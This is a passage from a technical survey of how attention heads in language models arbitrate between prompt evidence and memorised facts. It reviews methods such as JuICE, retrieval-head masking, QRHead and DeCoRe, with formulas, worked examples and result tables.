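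The reversals in heads 9.3 and 13.5 are harder to explain this way, but they come from one small model and one dataset. Head 9.3 might also write much the same thing in both cases while later heads use it differently. Logit attribution on both kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

### Helpful changes that cancel out

Li and colleagues also ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the memorised answer after a false passage, then removed the top-ranked heads together. The probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three. With ten removed it fell back to 0.14, although removing each of those heads alone had raised it.

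Li and colleagues compare this with self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, as the spare heads did in Wang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small. So the heads that score best individually aren't always the best set to change together.

### Just Run Twice

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", first looks for heads that have the same effect on every kind of prompt. For each head $h$ and each kind of prompt $j$, it adds up the change in the probability of the desired answer $y$ over a few examples $D_j$ and several scaling factors $\alpha$:

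$$s_j(h) = \sum_{x \in D_j} \sum_{\alpha} \left[ P(y \mid x,\; h \rightarrow h + \alpha h) - P(y \mid x) \right]$$

JuICE computes this score separately for positive factors, which strengthen the head, and negative ones, which weaken or reverse it. A head qualifies only if its score is at least zero for clean prompts, false sentences and false passages. Head 9.3 would therefore not qualify for weakening. JuICE adds up the three scores of each remaining head and keeps the top five in each direction for small models, or the top ten for larger ones. The main experiments used only four examples for this step.

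To answer a prompt, the model runs once without changes, and JuICE stores each selected head's output, $h^{(1)}$. The model then runs again on the same prompt, and JuICE adds a multiple of the stored output to whatever the head now produces, $h^{(2)}$:

$$h^{\text{new}} = h^{(2)} + \beta\, h^{(1)}$$

Heads chosen for strengthening get a $\beta$ between 0 and 5, and heads chosen for weakening get one between 0 and −3. Li and colleagues picked both values on validation data. For comparison, they tested a version called JuNE ("Just Run Once"), which selects heads the same way but uses $h^{(2)} + \beta h^{(2)}$, or ordinary head scaling by a factor of $1 + \beta$.

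An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, and we want the model to answer Warsaw. An earlier head and a later head each add 1 to Warsaw's lead over London, while the rest of the model subtracts 3. The later head's contribution falls by 0.75 for each extra point the earlier head adds. With $\beta = 2$, scaling triples a head's output.

| Change | Earlier head | Later head | Warsaw minus London | Probability of Warsaw |
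|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Earlier head tripled | +3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Later head tripled | +1 | +3 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Both tripled in one run | +3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Both changed using stored outputs | +3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.82 |

Tripling either head alone helps, but tripling both in one run makes Warsaw less likely than before, because the later head has switched to favouring London before its output is tripled. With JuICE, the later head still switches and produces −0.5 in the second run, but JuICE adds twice the stored value of +1, which brings the head's contribution to +1.5.

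### Results in both directions

Li and colleagues tested JuICE on 11 datasets and six base models with between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters. Six datasets measure whether the model gives the true answer about capitals, languages, athletes, authors, company founders or company headquarters. The other five measure whether it follows the prompt. Averaging the published results over the models and datasets gives these accuracies, in per cent:

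| Method | True answer, clean prompt | True answer, false sentence | True answer, false passage | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73 | 21 | 0 | 42 |
| Instruction | 73 | 34 | 10 | 43 |
| Context-aware decoding | – | – | – | 47 |
| PH3, 200 examples | 70 | 63 | 40 | 53 |
| JuNE | 73 | 66 | 59 | 50 |
| JuICE | 76 | 74 | 70 | 60 |

JuICE's clearest success is on false passages. In LLaMA3-8B, it raised the share of true answers from 0.4% to 84.7%, compared with 39.2% for PH3, the method that removes heads by their path-patching scores. When PH3 had only four examples for choosing heads, as JuICE did, its average on false passages fell to 24%.

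The second run accounts for only part of this. On false passages, JuNE beats PH3 by 19 points without any stored outputs, and storing them adds another 11. Most of the improvement over PH3 comes from how JuICE selects and scales heads, perhaps because its selection examples include false passages. Li and colleagues may also have run PH3 below its usual strength, since they list 1 to 15 as the numbers of heads it could remove, whereas Jin and colleagues tried 1% to 15% of all heads, or up to 154 heads in LLaMA2-7B.

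For the six factual datasets, Li and colleagues chose heads using only capitals, and the heads still worked on sports, books and companies. They say that PH3's heads transfer only to closely related subjects, but their own results are more favourable to PH3. When the prompt contained a false sentence, LLaMA2-7B with PH3 heads chosen on capitals scored 92.0% on authors and 74.0% on company headquarters, almost the same as with JuICE. When the prompt contained a false passage, the score on headquarters with the same heads was only 12.1%. Jin and colleagues had tested transfer only between relations within geography, so these results partly answer whether PH3's heads also work on other subjects.

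Some of JuICE's gains may have little to do with conflict between context and memory. On clean prompts, StableLM2-1.6B named the right author for 6.3% of books without JuICE and 56.2% with it. These prompts contained no false statement to contradict the model's memory, so JuICE may have changed the form of its answers or how readily it recalled authors.

The evidence for in-context grounding is less convincing. Four of the five datasets come from MemoTrap, where the model must give a familiar text an unusual ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". These test whether a model follows an instruction instead of completing a phrase it knows. Li and colleagues also used one of the four, proverb endings, to choose the heads, and JuICE made some of its largest gains on that dataset. Gemma-2b's accuracy on it rose from 26.5% to 74.6%.

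NQ-Swap is closer to ordinary use of evidence, because each question comes with a passage in which the original answer has been replaced. JuICE averages 36% on this dataset over the six models, compared with 22% for the unmodified models and 40% for context-aware decoding. JuICE scores higher than context-aware decoding on Gemma-2b and both LLaMA models but well below it on the other three. On StableLM2-1.6B, JuICE scores 13.0% and context-aware decoding scores 37.0%.

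JuICE needs very few examples to choose its heads. When Li and colleagues varied the number from one to ten in Gemma-2b, even one gave good results. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy more. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy after false passages fell from 84.7% to 70.7%, though the unmodified model scored below 2% on the same prompts.

The paper mentions a possible slight loss of speed and some extra memory use from the second run, but gives no figures. Two complete runs should roughly double the computation for each predicted token, as context-aware decoding does. Li and colleagues accept that their method may not suit applications where efficiency matters most.

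### How one head could learn both tasks

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how one head could contribute to both answers. Their model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks. It must learn two tasks whose prompts all end with the same query token $q$. In factual recall, a subject $s$ appears among random filler tokens, and the model must output the fact associated with $s$. In induction, it must output the token $b$ that followed an earlier $q$.

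The head in layer 1 is a previous-token head. From the final $q$, the head in layer 2 attends to the position after an earlier $q$ with score $C_1$ and to a subject with score $C_2$. It copies filler tokens with strength $C_3$ and turns subjects into their facts with strength $C_4$. A single head can therefore solve both tasks. If a prompt of $T$ tokens contains both a subject and an earlier $q$, the logits of the two answers are approximately

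$$\ell_b = \frac{C_3 e^{C_1}}{Z}, \qquad \ell_{\text{fact}} = \frac{C_4 e^{C_2}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2$$

The model outputs the fact if $C_4 e^{C_2}$ exceeds $C_3 e^{C_1}$, and $b$ otherwise. These constants depend partly on how many examples of each task the model has seen. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in the training data.

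Now suppose copying dominates and we remove both heads to obtain the fact. If we do this in a single run, nothing is left to carry information to the last position, so the model does no better than chance. JuICE with $\beta = -1$ also cancels the head in layer 1, but the head in layer 2 still runs. That head no longer receives information about which token followed $q$, so it favours the subject, and JuICE subtracts the head's stored output, which favoured $b$.

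For example, let $e^{C_1} = 20$, $e^{C_2} = 5$, $T = 7$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$. The stored logits are 0.67 for $b$ and 0.17 for the fact. In the second run the head produces 0.09 and 0.45. Subtracting the stored values leaves −0.58 for $b$ and +0.29 for the fact, so the model outputs the fact.

The proof that such a head can exist assumes random embeddings that are nearly orthogonal, so tokens barely interfere with one another. The proof that training can produce one assumes much more: exactly orthogonal embeddings, a perfect first layer, attention without the softmax, no position information and no repeated examples. This second proof shows that ordinary training can create a mixed head, but not that Gemma's heads arose this way. The comparison with single-run removal also favours JuICE, because the removal leaves the small model with no heads, while a real model would keep hundreds.

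### Heads that read a word and suppress it

A head can also read the context and push against it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false word 96% of the time. Logit attribution showed that heads such as 9.6 and 10.0 pushed towards "Google" over "Apple", while heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of the push in the other direction.

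Both groups attended mainly to "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 each lowered its logit by about 1.1 and had no unusual effect on the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads cut true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. When these heads attended more to the evidence, the model became less likely to use it. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised true answers to about 50%, and the same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised them from 30% to 50%.

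Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and concluded that such heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening them can make the model less likely to repeat even a true fact from the prompt. If so, "memory heads" is a misleading name, because the heads favor "Apple" only by lowering the score of "Google". Suppression could also contribute to self-repair. If a head lowers the score of "Google" more when earlier heads raise it more, ablating one of those earlier heads also weakens the suppression, so the score falls less than expected.

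*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B but found problems with the data. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only statements that the model completes correctly without the false sentence, but just 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met that condition. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". With the two heads strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject categories, all related to vehicles and technology.

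Turning the final sentence into a question had as large an effect as changing the heads. On a corrected set of prompts, strengthening the heads raised GPT-2's true answers from 5% to about 45%. Using a question instead of a repeated sentence, with the heads unchanged, gave 50%. Both changes together gave 64%, but about a third of the answers then named neither company. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suspect that the work is spread over more heads in that model, or that logit attribution fails to find the important ones.

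### When two memories conflict

Heads can also carry two memorised answers at once. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. The researchers then asked for the disputed fact without supplying any evidence, using prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of". When a model gave one of its two memorised answers, they tried to make it give the other.

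For JuICE, they skipped Li and colleagues' selection step, took the 30 heads that contributed most to the desired answer and strengthened them with a factor of 5. These are the shares of answers that each method switched:

| Model | JuICE, synthetic biographies | Ablation, synthetic biographies | Activation patching, synthetic biographies | JuICE, real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.960 | 0.646 | 0.772 | 0.777 |
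| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.915 | 0.432 | 0.959 | 0.573 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.994 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.839 | 0.425 | 0.984 | 0.483 |

Activation patching replaces heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt about someone else, for whom the model gives the desired answer. It did better than JuICE in two of the four models. JuICE was much less successful on real-world facts, where the researchers could not control what the models had seen in pretraining. Both methods also require knowing the desired answer in advance, which makes the task easier than getting a model to prefer memory or context in general.

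Pham and colleagues then discarded every head that contributed strongly to both answers. For the synthetic biographies, this left an average of only 7 to 14 of the 30 heads, so more than half had supported both answers. Using only the remaining heads raised JuICE's success on these biographies to between 0.970 and 0.998. Ablation improved even more, from 0.476 to 0.994 in OPT-2.7B. Mixed heads therefore seem to be common in this setting too, and avoiding them helps even without a second run.

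The useful heads also varied from person to person. Pham and colleagues selected heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people and replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a copy of the model trained without the contradictory biographies. This switched at most 52% of answers about the fictional people and 29% of answers about real-world facts.

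## Heads that copy answers out of long prompts

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, the evidence is a sentence or a short passage close to the question. When a prompt is thousands of tokens long, the model first has to find the relevant part. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced this step to a small group of attention heads, which they named retrieval heads. These heads attend to the relevant span while the model copies or uses it.

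### Counting copied tokens

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model is given a long text with one unrelated sentence, the needle, hidden in it, and a question that only the needle answers. One needle that Wu and colleagues used was the claim that the best way to enjoy sunny weather in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

They count a token as copied by a head if two conditions hold when the model writes it. The head's highest attention weight must fall on a position inside the needle, and the token at that position must be the one the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

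$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "Mara hid the spare key under a blue flower pot", each word is one token, and the model answers by repeating the sentence. As it writes "under", "blue", "flower" and "pot", the head attends most to the same word in the needle. As it writes "spare", the head attends most to "key", which doesn't count because the words differ. For the other five words, the head attends most to the first token of the prompt. The head has copied four tokens out of ten, so its score is 0.4.

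The score doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "blue", an induction head can find "blue" in the needle and attend to "flower", which also counts as copying.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed in models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Some retrieval heads responded only to certain words or contexts, but 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B copied at least one token in every test.

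### What happens without retrieval heads

Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. Masking only the strongest retrieval heads led the models to give incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not Dolores Park. Masking more heads led them to invent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Models sometimes invented answers without masking, and in those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, an attention sink.

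Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions that GPT-4 had written about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The paper reports reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%, and no significant effect from masking other heads.

Masking retrieval heads made the model's answers considerably worse on mathematics, general knowledge and questions that combine several facts when it reasoned step by step, but made little difference when it had to answer immediately. In its step-by-step reasoning, the masked model overlooked information in the question and relied on false details. Wu and colleagues suggest that immediate answers come mainly from knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, whereas each step of written reasoning refers back to earlier text.

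The tests used needles and news questions chosen so that the model could not answer them from memory, which ensures that a correct answer comes from the prompt. They show that retrieval heads help a model find and copy evidence, but they don't test whether the model would use evidence that contradicts a memorised answer.

### Position, and disagreement between detectors

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found retrieval heads in four newer or comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where they made up 4% to 9% of all heads. The needle, the text to be retrieved from the prompt, was a random five-character code. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, and masking 58 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B reduced accuracy to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

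The study's main question was how these heads depend on rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most open models use to represent word order. RoPE rotates pairs of components in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Pair $i$ turns by $\theta^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\theta$ is a constant that developers raise to support longer prompts. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, while the slowest pair in OLMo-2 takes about 2.6 million.

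The number of retrieval heads did not consistently fall as $\theta$ increased across the four models. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so this is weak evidence about $\theta$ itself. The evidence that retrieval heads depend on slow components is stronger because Bayram changed those components directly. Setting the 32 slowest of 128 components to zero in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random components left it at 98%. Slow components still distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart, which a head needs to reach a distant needle.

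The same experiments show that intervening on too few heads can hide a model's dependence on the slow components. In Mistral-7B, zeroing these components in 30 of the 97 retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only half a point, while zeroing them in all 97 lowered it by 69 points.

The results also depend on how the heads are detected. Bayram mostly used a quick method that checks where each head attends most at the answer position, and compared it with a stricter score based on attention while the model writes the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads picked by either method were picked by both. In Mistral, when the quick method chose the groups, changing supposedly unrelated heads also damaged recall, probably because some of the real retrieval heads had ended up in the comparison group. This didn't happen when the stricter score chose the groups. The study has one author, covers only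 the needle task and has not been independently replicated.

### Evidence that the model uses without repeating

A copy score misses heads that find evidence the model uses but doesn't copy. If a document calls someone a physician and the model answers "doctor", no token matches. The same happens if the model adds two figures from a report or answers "no" because a chapter contradicts a claim. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by how much the words of the question attend to the relevant documents, regardless of what the model then writes.

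Their method, QRHead, needs examples with a question $q$, a set of documents and labels for the relevant ones, $D^*$. It doesn't need the answers. For each head $h$, the score is

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{t_q \in q} \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight from a token in the question to a token in a relevant document. If the total attention from a question's four tokens to the relevant documents is 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the head scores 0.25. The method averages this score over the examples and keeps the highest-scoring heads.

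Zhang and colleagues selected one set of heads using 70 questions about long chat histories and another using 128 questions from Natural Questions. The selection was fairly stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, any two of three separate 128-question samples produced at least 51 of the same top 64 heads.

Only 8 of QRHead's top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the top 32 by copy score. Masking QRHead's top 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 by copy score did much less damage. The copy score therefore misses important heads even on the task it was designed for.

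QRHead improves answers without changing any head. The model reads all the passages and the question, and the method ranks the passages by the attention they receive from 16 selected heads, or 32 in the largest model. Some passages attract attention regardless of the question, so the method subtracts the score each passage receives when the question is just "N/A". The model then answers from the highest-ranked passages alone.

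On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 28.1% with the whole history to 48.6% with ten selected passages. On CLIPPER, where the model checks claims about whole books, the results depended on the model's size. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 63.9% with the full book to 74.1% with five selected chapters. The 3-billion-parameter model couldn't make good use of the selected chapters. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 25.2% to 24.4%, even though its heads had found 94.6% of the relevant chapters.

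Zhang and colleagues also tested re-ranking, or reordering the results of a first search, on the BEIR collection of search tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, QRHead scored 49.7 on a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, compared with 48.5 when all the model's heads contributed and 38.4 for the original keyword search. With the 70-billion-parameter model, QRHead scored 50.1, while a method that asks the model to sort the passages in over 200 separate calls scored 51.9.

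Heads chosen by QRscore outperform copy-scored heads mostly because of the score itself, rather than the data used to choose them. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the BEIR passages, heads in Llama-3.1-8B chosen by copy score on an artificial needle task reached 43.4. Heads chosen by QRscore on the same task reached 46.8, and choosing them on real questions instead added less than a point.

### What the words around a name contribute

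Both scores suggest that a few heads do the copying. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens before those heads act. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, short prompts containing one of 100 names, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question asking for the name.

They first let the model read the name in only one block of consecutive layers at a time. Blocks in the second half of the model were often enough to recover the name, but no block in the first half was. With the best 12-layer blocks, the success rate was close to 100%. Two groups of layers mattered most, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Preventing the model from attending to the name in either group also caused the most failures.

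The late layers still relied on other parts of the prompt. He and colleagues next stopped the surrounding tokens from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model now referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, it often gave a wrong answer. For example, when asked which item in a list was a person's name, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel".

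In those two formats, the answer position attended much less to the name. Restoring that attention to its normal level made nearly all the answers identify the right person again. Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in just two layers also helped considerably, and layers 5 and 6 worked best.

The surrounding tokens mainly seem to help later layers find the name, much as some heads in GPT-2 small direct the name movers towards "Mary". They do not usually store a copy of the name. When the answer position could attend to them but not to the name, the model almost always answered incorrectly. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" produced more correct answers, though most were still wrong. Adding "a human" or someone else's profession barely helped.

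This weakens the claim that copying happens in a few heads. Masking a retrieval head can stop the copying, but so can blocking attention between other tokens many layers earlier. A copy score would miss the heads responsible for that earlier step because it measures attention only while the model writes the answer. QRscore might identify some of them, since it measures how the question's tokens attend to the evidence. That could help explain why masking QRHead's heads hurt performance on the needle test more, although neither study tests the connection.

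The title's claim that late layers "alone" can copy also needs qualifying. Before testing blocks of layers, He and colleagues removed the examples in which the model named the wrong person once the surrounding tokens could no longer attend to the name. They also counted answers like "George" as successes. The late layers are therefore sufficient for the easier cases and for identifying the person, but not for reproducing the exact name in general. The study covers one model and short prompts, and it tests whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads copy the name.

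### Training against a model without retrieval heads

If masking retrieval heads makes answers worse, the worse answers can serve as training data. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, did this with a method called RetMask. They took instructions from ordinary chat logs and generated two responses to each, one with the normal model and one with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the normal response, using direct preference optimisation, which minimises

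$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the normal response and $y_l$ the response from the masked model. The model being trained assigns probabilities $\pi$, and the original model assigns probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when training makes the normal response more likely relative to the masked one.

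The main test was HELMET, a collection of tasks with long prompts. As controls, Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of heads chosen at random, or chosen only from heads that are not retrieval heads. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Before training | RetMask | Random heads | Non-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling planted facts | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
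| Answering from retrieved passages | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Citing sources | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 84.3 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.7 | 43.8 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| Summarising | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Re-ranking gives the best evidence that the choice of heads matters, because RetMask improved it while both controls made it worse. Citation improved by 70% in relative terms, but from a very low starting point. RetMask's largest gain in points was on summarising, but both controls gained more there, so that improvement has little to do with retrieval heads. Training against responses from a smaller model, with no heads masked, raised the average to 47.5, a gain about half as large as RetMask's.

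The gains were smaller in the other models. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised Qwen3-8B's score from 44.7 to 45.6, while masking random heads raised it to 45.9. RetMask was ahead at shorter lengths. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B gained about half a point at 64,000 tokens, their longest setting.

Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best in models where a few heads do most of the retrieval, such as Llama-3.1. When retrieval is spread over more heads, the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones, so the two responses differ less. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on very few models, and the scores of the Olmo-3 version trained for reasoning aren't comparable with the rest.

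The models mostly kept their other abilities. Llama-3.1's programming score fell from 0.71 to 0.68, and the instruction-tuned Olmo-3's mathematics score fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Scores on difficult science questions rose in three of the four models, which the authors say may be a general effect of this kind of training.

### Finding evidence and preferring it to memory

HELMET tests whether a model can use a long prompt, not whether it follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tested both, using the masked model while generating answers instead of for training. DeCoRe contrasts the normal model with a copy whose retrieval heads are masked. In terms of probabilities for the next token $x_t$, the contrast is

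$$p(x_t) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t)\right]$$

In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the normal model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when the model is less certain.

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London. The normal model gives London a probability of 0.4 and Warsaw 0.6, while the masked model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The normal model's entropy is 0.67, and DeCoRe raises London's probability to 0.69. But if the normal model gives Warsaw 0.99, its entropy is only 0.06 and the correction almost disappears. This version therefore changes the probabilities least when the model is most confident in its memorised answer.

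Gema and colleagues compared DeCoRe with context-aware decoding. These are results for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | No change | DeCoRe | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (XSum) | 47.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Unusual endings to familiar texts (MemoTrap) | 65.9 | 74.1 | – |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 78.3 | 76.4 | – |
| Natural Questions with a passage | 69.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
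| Passage with the answer replaced (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning over documents (MuSiQue) | 69.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 56.6 | 56.4 | – |
| PopQA, no passage | 26.6 | 26.9 | – |
| Natural Questions, no passage | 29.0 | 29.0 | – |

DeCoRe helped most with summaries and MemoTrap. It hardly changed factual recall, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that immediate answers from memory don't depend much on retrieval heads. The DeCoRe paper says the method improves the base models on all the faithfulness tests, but the 8-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at following explicit instructions.

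NQ-Swap is the most direct test of whether a model follows the passage over its memory, because each passage contradicts the answer the model is likely to remember. DeCoRe gained 5.5 points there, while context-aware decoding gained 13.6 without selecting any heads. Context-aware decoding also helped Llama3-70B-Instruct more, raising its score from 76.1 to 84.7, compared with 79.8 for DeCoRe.

The unmodified 8-billion-parameter model scored 9 points lower on NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the usual answer, than on ordinary passages. With DeCoRe, the gap was still about 5 points. These gaps are only a rough measure of the conflict's effect, because the two sets of questions may differ. The model could evidently find answers in passages of this kind, but it gave those answers less often when they conflicted with what it had learned in training.

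Gema and colleagues also found that DeCoRe's accuracy on NQ-Swap tended to fall as they masked more retrieval heads, while its accuracy on summaries and MemoTrap tended to rise.

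## Heads for instructions, retrieval and memory in question answering

To answer a question about a passage, a model has to process the question as well as copy from the passage. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked separately for heads that process the question, heads that fetch the answer from the passage and heads that supply it from memory. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

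Their questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and NQ-Swap, where the original answer in each passage is replaced with a different one. The models answered with no passage, a passage containing the true answer, the top result of a Wikipedia search or, on NQ-Swap only, the altered passage. For more controlled tests, the researchers had Llama write 4,255 short biographies from facts in Wikidata, a public database.

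### Passing relevance back from the answer

Ablation needs a run for each head, but relevance propagation scores every head in a single backward pass. It treats the logit of the answer token as a total amount of relevance and divides this among the components that produced it, layer by layer, back to the input. Where unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the sum at unit $j$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

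If a unit has relevance 8 and receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2.

This rule doesn't cover attention, where the model multiplies weights by values and both depend on the prompt. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to attention layers by splitting the relevance of each product $a_{ij}v_j$ equally between the weight and the value. The weight's share passes back through the softmax to the query and the key, so the method accounts for where a head attends as well as what information it takes from there.

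The equal split is a convention, and it can make the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the product is calculated as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is calculated as 2 × (3 × 4). In both cases, setting any factor to zero lowers the result by 24.

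You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing each word from sentences that BERT, an older language model, was classifying. The correlation was only 0.22, against 0.52 for a simpler variant that gives the attention weights no relevance. On longer film reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. These results concern words in BERT, not heads in Llama, but they are a reason to check any relevance ranking with ablation.

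### In-context heads and parametric heads

Let $z_i^h$ be the mixture of values that head $h$ computes at position $i$, before the output matrix. Kahardipraja and colleagues add up the positive relevance of all its components $k$ at all positions when the model gives answer $y$:

$$R^h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\big(R(z_i^h \mid y)_k,\, 0\big)$$

They calculate this for the replaced answer when the model reads an altered passage, and for the true answer when the model answers correctly without a passage. The difference between the two averages is the head's score:

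$$D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{replaced}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

The 100 highest-scoring heads are the in-context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are the parametric heads. Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each, and Gemma has 672. Parametric heads resemble the memory heads described by Yu and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, except that they are identified without a knowledge conflict.

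Selecting heads by a difference score misses those that do both jobs. A head with an average relevance of 5 in both conditions scores 0, while a head that averages 2 in the first condition and 0 in the second scores 2. The mixed heads that Li and colleagues described could therefore fall outside both groups. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads with intermediate scores aren't specialised.

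In all three models, the in-context heads are concentrated in the middle layers, with parametric heads before and after them. *AttnComp* (2025) offers some independent support, having found that certain middle-layer heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models attend noticeably more to relevant evidence.

Ablation confirmed that both groups matter. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. In Llama, removing 20 heads from the relevant group lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of passage. Removing all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen, as in Wu and colleagues' work, by their attention to the evidence. The researchers scored the heads only on NQ-Swap, but the effects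 also appeared on TriviaQA.

The two groups are not fully independent. Removing in-context heads noticeably lowered recall even when the prompt contained no passage to retrieve from, while removing parametric heads made little difference when a passage was present.

Removing either group also changes which source the model follows when the passage contradicts its memory. The table shows recall, in per cent, on NQ-Swap with altered passages, for the true answer when in-context heads are removed and for the replacement answer when parametric heads are removed.

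| Model and heads removed | None | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, in-context | 9.5 | 24.1 | 35.1 | 16.9 |
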